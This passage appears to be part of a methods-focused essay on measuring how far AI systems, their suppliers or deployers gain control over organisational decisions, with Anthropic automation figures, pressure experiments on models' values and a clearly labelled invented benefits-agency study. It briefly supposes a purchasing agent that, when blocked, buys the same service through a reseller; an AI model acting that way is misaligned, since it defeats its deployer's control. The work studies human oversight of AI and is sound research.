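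Other Claude models did the rating, and over 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's. This check is weaker than it sounds because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so satisfaction doesn't show that people have kept control. Such conversations also became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any cause, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over that period.

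The study cannot measure de facto power in an organisation, partly because it covers consumers and looks at one conversation at a time. It also counts deferring to an AI as disempowering only if doing so leaves people with false beliefs or with judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. A minister who signed everything a chatbot proposed and sincerely agreed with it would not count as disempowered.

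Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring control inside an organisation. It uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Using its own models to rate the work from internal messages and documents, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

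The index measures who does the work. A task reaches AL4 whether a researcher or Claude suggested it, and "supervises" could mean reading every line or glancing at the result. To find out who decides what to do, researchers could record which experiment they would run next, then ask Claude for its choice. If they usually ran Claude's choice when the two differed, that would be evidence of Claude's influence, even on tasks rated well below AL4.

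Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes empirical information on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Giving outsiders access helps only to a limited extent. METR examined Anthropic's data for 11 weeks in 2026, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

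### The system, its supplier or its deployer

If a bank's decisions follow its AI system's recommendations, the influence may belong to the company that trained the model, the bank that wrote the system's standing instructions, the employee who typed the question, or the system itself. Researchers can separate the first three by changing one party's input and keeping the rest the same.

Suppose a bank, the *deployer*, changes its AI model's instruction from "favour growth" to "avoid risk", and the share of loans approved falls from 60 to 48 per cent. If the bank had kept the old instruction but used another supplier's model, the share would have been 55 per cent. Changing the instruction therefore lowered approvals by 12 percentage points, while changing the supplier would have lowered them by five. These effects depend on how much the instructions and models differ, so researchers should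 compare changes that could realistically happen.

Park's experiments isolate a supplier's effect. They used 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fits values such as safety and honesty and another that serves a legitimate business aim. In one, contamination in a food factory is rising but still legal, and the company can stop production or continue. Park then added a sentence about shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and checked whether the model switched from its usual answer to the business option. The models included two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama, from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect such values.

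| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the safety or honesty option | Switches under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after this training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Since both Llama versions have the same architecture and got the same questions, the difference in training explains the fall from 67 to 9 per cent. Part of that fall required only a small change in the model's preferences, though, because even where the earlier version favoured the safe option, it chose it only 58 per cent of the time on average.

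No such comparison exists for GPT and Claude, because their makers do not release the versions from before this training. The figures for these two models show how firmly they hold a position, but not why. Both are also small models from 2025, and a deployer can write instructions much longer than one sentence.

The results still suggest that a company's choice of supplier partly determines which matters it can steer. In cases about physical safety or honesty, neither commercial model ever switched. In cases about the welfare of outsiders, GPT switched 78 per cent of the time and Claude 11 per cent. A company may well be glad that its adviser cannot be talked into hiding a defect. The experiment measures who sets the limits, not whether they are good.

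An organisation could also search its own records. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift power to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. He proposes comparing decision logs with an organisation's authority on paper, and separately auditing who designs its agents, but has not yet tested the method. An audit inside one organisation would probably find the manager who sets an agent's budget but could easily miss limits that the supplier built in during training.

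Influence that belongs to the system itself is the hardest to establish. Suppose a purchasing agent keeps ordering from one cloud provider, although neither the agent's supplier nor its deployer wants it to. This could be an accident of the training data, which can change outcomes without giving anybody control. Researchers could block the provider's website in a test environment. If the orders stop, the pattern was probably an accident. If the agent buys the same service through a reseller, the system is steering towards that outcome. This is the same kind of evidence as an elite finding new ways around a reform.

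### Delegation that can be taken back

Aghion and Tirole's superior can always overrule her subordinate, and delegation to an AI system looks similar as long as the deployer can end it at a bearable cost. A deployer will keep a system that departs from its wishes as long as

*LT* < *C*,

where *L* is the yearly loss from decisions that the deployer would have made differently, *T* is the number of years it looks ahead, and *C* is the cost of taking the decisions back. If *C* is €3 million and *T* is five years, the deployer will put up with losses of up to €600,000 a year. If the experienced staff then leave and *C* rises to €10 million, it will put up with €2 million a year.

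A supplier could therefore gain room to act against the deployer's wishes without using any of it. Decisions would look the same, so a researcher who studied only decisions would miss the change. Researchers have to measure the cost *C* separately, from the exit terms in contracts, the number of people who could still do the work, and the time needed to replace the system. An unplanned outage gives a rough idea of *C* in the short run. Having randomly chosen offices work without the system for a week gives a better measure.

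Hiring records give an early warning. The share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). If fewer people learn the work and nobody has time to check it, taking the work back from AI becomes harder. But Anthropic was growing quickly and reorganising at the time, so AI may not be the only reason the junior share fell.

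Its customers report something similar. According to HeadTopics, about two-thirds of the 58 said they had reduced hiring because of AI, though ten had increased it. One law firm found that its junior lawyers were getting less practice at drafting, so it now has them correct the AI's first drafts with senior colleagues. That should help keep *C* low, even if it saves less time.

Competition can make delegation irreversible even when each company could technically end it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to those that hand over more control. For one company, *C* then includes the customers it would lose. If all the companies stopped delegating together, none would lose customers to a rival, and *C* might be small. A study of one company would therefore find that the company cannot afford to take back control, while a study of the whole industry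 might find that the companies could do so together.

### When everyone uses the same models

Most of the methods require a comparison with people who work without the system, and such people are becoming rarer. By August 2026, AI was collaborating on or leading over 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Mint. The customers who dismissed employees for refusing to use AI removed the most obvious comparison group.

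If adoption spreads to the comparison group, the measured effect shrinks:

measured difference = true effect × (adoption among users − adoption in the comparison group).

Suppose a model shifts officials' decisions by 10 points. If 95 per cent of officials in one group of cities use it, and 85 per cent in the other, the groups differ by only one point. Researchers would find almost no effect when the model had the most influence. Dividing the one point by 0.10 would recover the true effect but also multiply any error by ten.

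Comparing an organisation with its own past avoids this problem, but the past period may itself have been unusual. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated that its benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Infobae reports that METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. A record of decisions from before AI arrived has the same weakness, because those years may have been unusual without anyone noticing.

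A large number of organisations does not help much if they share a few models. Suppose that 200 councils use four models, 50 councils to each, and that councils with the same model have a fifth of the variation in their decisions in common. The number of independent observations is then not 200 but

200 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 19.

Researchers can still compare councils that use different models to see how much the choice of model matters, but this cannot reveal an influence that all the models share. If every model recommended slightly longer contracts than officials used to sign, contracts would lengthen everywhere and the comparison would show no difference.

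An organisation that is about to adopt an AI system could keep a comparison group by choosing 5 per cent of its offices at random to carry on without it. It could also store the version of the model that the other offices use. Both are easy to do before adoption. To set up the comparison group later, the organisation would first have to find people who still know how to do the work without the system.

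## A worked study of one agency that uses an AI adviser

The agency in this section is invented, and so are all its results. It decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. A supplier's AI tool reads each claim first, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and flags it for refusal if the score is above 0.70. An officer then reads the file and signs the decision. The agency can truthfully say that people make every decision, as real agencies do. "Real people always make the final call", a spokesperson for Britain's benefits department said of its model for spotting fraud in requests for advance payments, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

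### Naming the decision and the suspected power-holder

The study records only whether an officer approves or refuses each claim, so that the decisions can be counted. It ignores the amount paid and the time taken. It also excludes claims that leave the officer no choice, such as those where the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, because they cannot show who has influence. The 100,000 claims are the ones that remain.

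Several parties could hold the suspected power. The flag may sway the officers, but the supplier trains the model behind it, and the agency's policy unit chose the threshold of 0.70. The researchers start with the flag because its recommendation is on record for every claim. They also keep a dated list of every change to the model, the threshold and the officers' instructions, with the name of whoever approved it. If the flag does sway the officers, this list will help show who controls it.

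### Recording unaided decisions

The agency hides the tool's result on a random 2 per cent of claims. The tool flags 20,000 claims a year, so this gives about 400 decisions a year on claims that would have had a flag. The screen has to say "not scored" for the hidden cases, because officers would take a missing flag as a sign that the claim was sound. Officers could instead write down a decision before they see the flag, but this takes time, and they may then stick to what they wrote. Decisions from before the tool arrived would take no extra work to collect, but claimants and rules may have changed since.

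*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar real trial, which covered 4,681 reports to an American child protection agency. Teams deciding which families to investigate could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families, and decided about the others without it. They consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions for which it was available. The invented agency should also log whether staff open each flag, because an unopened flag cannot influence their decision.

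The agency also runs the tool on claims from the year before officers began using it. This second baseline will help show whether officers have learned to imitate the tool.

### Fixing the tests in advance

The researchers plan three more tests, which use the cut-off, an outage and a change of version. Before they see any results, they write down which claims each test covers, how they will calculate the estimate and which results would support which conclusion. Otherwise they could try ten ranges of scores around the cut-off and report the one with the largest jump.

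They also have to choose which score to use, because the tool recalculates it when a claimant sends new documents. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) describes the same problem with hospital alerts, where a patient's highest score correctly shows whether an alert went off, but the alert can change later scores. The agency therefore uses the first score that the officer saw.

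Suppose that 3,000 claims score between 0.65 and 0.70, another 3,000 score between 0.70 and 0.75, and officers refuse about half of them. If the researchers simply compared the two refusal rates, the standard error would be

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 3.6 points.

Officers would refuse more of the higher-scoring claims anyway, so the researchers fit a line on each side of 0.70 and compare the two lines at that score instead of comparing simple averages. A fitted line is less certain at its end than in its middle. When scores are evenly spread, the variance at the end is four times that of a simple average, so the standard error doubles to 2.6 points and the smallest detectable gap rises to about 7 points.

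The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives the same factor of four, and a factor of 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve centred on the cut-off. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report from the US Institute of Education Sciences, adds that the loss is probably larger than calculations that assume straight lines suggest.

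If the flag raised refusals by 5 points, this study would find a significant jump only about half the time. Detecting 5 points reliably would take about 6,300 claims on each side, or two years of data. Many published studies have less statistical power. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) checked 64 political science analyses, and only 22 per cent had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be 10 points here.

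### Invented results

| Test | Refusal rates compared | Effect of the flag, in points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flags | 75% with the flag, 65% without | 10 | 5 to 15 |
| Cut-off | 56% just above 0.70, 44% just below | 12 | 7 to 17 |
| Outage | 75% on normal days, 66% without the tool | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| Version change | See the next table | 10.5 | 7 to 14 |

**Hidden flags.** Officers would have refused 65 of every 100 flagged claims anyway. The flag changed the decision on 10 of the other 35, or 29 per cent of the contested cases. The tool also seems to have reassured officers about the claims it did not flag. They refused 15 per cent of these, compared with 17 per cent when the agency hid the result.

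Over a year, this means the agency refuses about 2,000 more flagged claims and 1,600 fewer of the rest. Total refusals rise by only 400, so a researcher who looked just at the overall refusal rate would miss most of the tool's influence.

The average refusal rates in the two ranges were 41 and 59 per cent, a gap of 18 points. Based on the fitted lines, 6 of those points come from the normal rise in refusals with the score, which leaves a jump of 12 points at the cut-off.

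The tool failed for three days. Officers still decided the usual 400 claims a day, and the researchers later calculated that the tool would have flagged 240 of the 1,200. The standard error would be 3.1 percentage points if those 240 decisions were independent, but a strict supervisor or a batch of similar claims can affect a whole day's decisions. If decisions made on the same day share 2 per cent of their variation, the standard error is 4.9 points.

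Even that is too optimistic with only three days, because the usual formula needs adjusting when there are few separate groups of observations (*Powerful Switchback Experiments*, 2026). In a switchback experiment, an organisation turns a system on and off in randomly chosen periods. If the agency did this on 20 random days, the standard error would fall to about 1.9 points.

On 1 July the supplier replaced the model with a new version. The researchers ran both versions on all claims from the quarters before and after the change.

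| Claims per quarter | Refused before the update | Refused after it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that only the new version flags | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| 1,000 that only the old version flags | 57% | 46% | −11 |
| 23,000 on which the versions agree | 25% | 26% | +1 |

Refusals rose by one point among claims on which the versions agree. After adjusting for this general rise, gaining a flag raised refusals by 9 points and losing one lowered them by 12, an average effect of 10.5 points.

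Researchers can also use the adoption date as a cut-off. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) compared defendants booked just before and just after a Texas county adopted risk scores. Judges released more defendants without requiring money after the scores were adopted.

### Reading the tests together

The four estimates lie between 9 and 12 percentage points. Each test has a different weakness, and four separate flaws are unlikely to have produced nearly the same figure. The flag very probably raises the chance of refusal by about 10 points. Officers still decided against the flag in about seven of every ten contested cases, so they kept most, but not all, of the power over flagged claims.

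The model update changed about 210 decisions a quarter, and the list of changes shows that nobody at the agency approved it. The contract let the supplier update the model at any time. The agency had therefore lost control of those decisions, although an officer signed every one.

The supplier gained influence only if it wanted the change. Records showing that it deliberately became stricter with self-employed claimants would be evidence of this. If the agency's policy unit had instead lowered the threshold and refusals had risen by the same amount, the officers would have lost the same power, but to their own superiors.

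Suppose that the jump at the cut-off was still 12 points, but refusals hardly changed when claims gained or lost a flag after the version change. The supplier may have programmed the old version to give any claim with a missing payslip a score of at least 0.71. Officers may then have been refusing claims because of the missing payslip rather than the flag.

Claims decided before the agency introduced the tool can test this. If scoring them with the old version already reveals a jump at 0.70, officers were reacting to the facts of the claim. If the jump appeared only once the tool was in use, officers may have learned from the old version which claims to refuse and kept refusing them after it was replaced. They may also have stopped opening the flags after the update, which can be checked in the logs.

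If officers refuse 75 per cent of flagged claims whether or not they see the flag, with no jump at 0.70 and no shift after the update, the tool predicts their decisions without changing them, and the officers are still deciding. But the hidden sample alone could not rule out an effect of up to about 5 points. Officers may also have adopted the tool's standards, in which case they would refuse more of these claims than they did before they had the tool.

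### How the study can fail

An officer who has learned the threshold may discount the flag on a claim that scores 0.71 because it is barely over, which makes the jump smaller. An officer who wants to avoid a flag might also re-enter a claimant's income until the score falls to 0.69. About 600 claims should fall in each hundredth of the score, so 800 just below the threshold and 400 just above it would be a clear sign of this re-entry. Hiding the score from officers would help. Caseworkers who review claims scored by a British benefits algorithm do not see the risk score, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*.

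Claimants' advisers may work out which answers trigger a flag and word applications to avoid them. This would also produce bunching below 0.70, but the bunching would appear in the first score, before any officer has opened the file. Claims just below the line would come from advice centres more often than claims just above it.

**Officers queue claims during an outage.** If officers put off doubtful claims until the tool returns, the claims they decide during the outage are unusually easy. The signs are fewer decisions during the outage, a surge afterwards and an unusual mix of recalculated scores. The researchers should then compare claims by the day they were due, regardless of when officers decided them. If a third of the claims waited and were flagged after all, the gap would shrink from 9 points to 6, and dividing 6 by two-thirds would recover the 9.

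The supplier retrains the tool on the officers' decisions. Agreement between the tool and the officers will then rise, either because the tool has learned from them or because they are following it. The agency can tell which by running each new version on the same 1,000 old claims. If the scores move towards what officers decided at the time, the tool is learning from them. If the scores stay the same while officers' unaided decisions move towards the tool's flags, the officers are following the tool.

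Retraining also undermines the cut-off test, because earlier decisions then affect later scores. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose a correction that calculates what each patient would have scored under earlier models and thresholds. So far they have tested it only in simulations. To use the correction, the agency must keep every old model and threshold.

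### What real records would allow

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has some of the most useful records of this kind. Since August 2016 its child protection staff have used a tool that scores reports of neglect from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the screen recommends an investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

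*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses 79,725 of these reports from 2010 to 2019. The data include the decision on each report and a code for the staff member who handled the call. They also include the score from the version in use at the time and, for reports since 2013, the score the latest version would have given.

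Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry lists the data and laws the tool uses. It also states that caseworkers make the final decision and that the city has assessed the tool's impact on privacy and fundamental rights.

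| Step | Allegheny County's records | The Dutch register entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and who formally makes it | Yes | Yes |
| Record unaided decisions | Decisions from before August 2016, scored later | No |
| Cut-off | Only roughly | No |
| Outage | Only with a record of when the tool was down | No |
| Version change | Yes, the county has updated the tool several times | No |

The cut-off test would be rough because the score has only 20 steps, so a family that scores 17 may differ a good deal from one that scores 18. The jump at the cut-off would also combine the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the county's own rule on supervisor approval.

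For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so staff saw scores that differed from the correct ones. This gave researchers something close to an unapproved version change to study. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, looked at reports whose correct score called for a recommendation to investigate. Staff investigated 58 per cent of such reports before the tool arrived and 71 per cent afterwards. By the formula for contested cases, the tool's arrival moved 13 of a possible 42 points, or about three in ten.

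Yet staff investigated these reports about equally often regardless of the score the faulty tool displayed. This resembles a jump without a shift after a version change. Staff could see the family's records and hear what the caller said, so they may have noticed the risk themselves. The tool may still have influenced them by changing what they looked for. In their trial, Grimon and Mills found signs in the teams' notes that the score directed attention to other information, such as recent changes in the family.

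Registers could become more useful if they recorded changes. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes a proposal for a German national register that would time-stamp every change to an entry. That could give researchers the dates for a version test, though they would still need the decisions. Existing registers also have large gaps. The paper cites a study which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

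Outsiders also need the model itself to rescore old claims. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities for access to their welfare-scoring systems. Only Rotterdam handed over the model, its source code and its training data.
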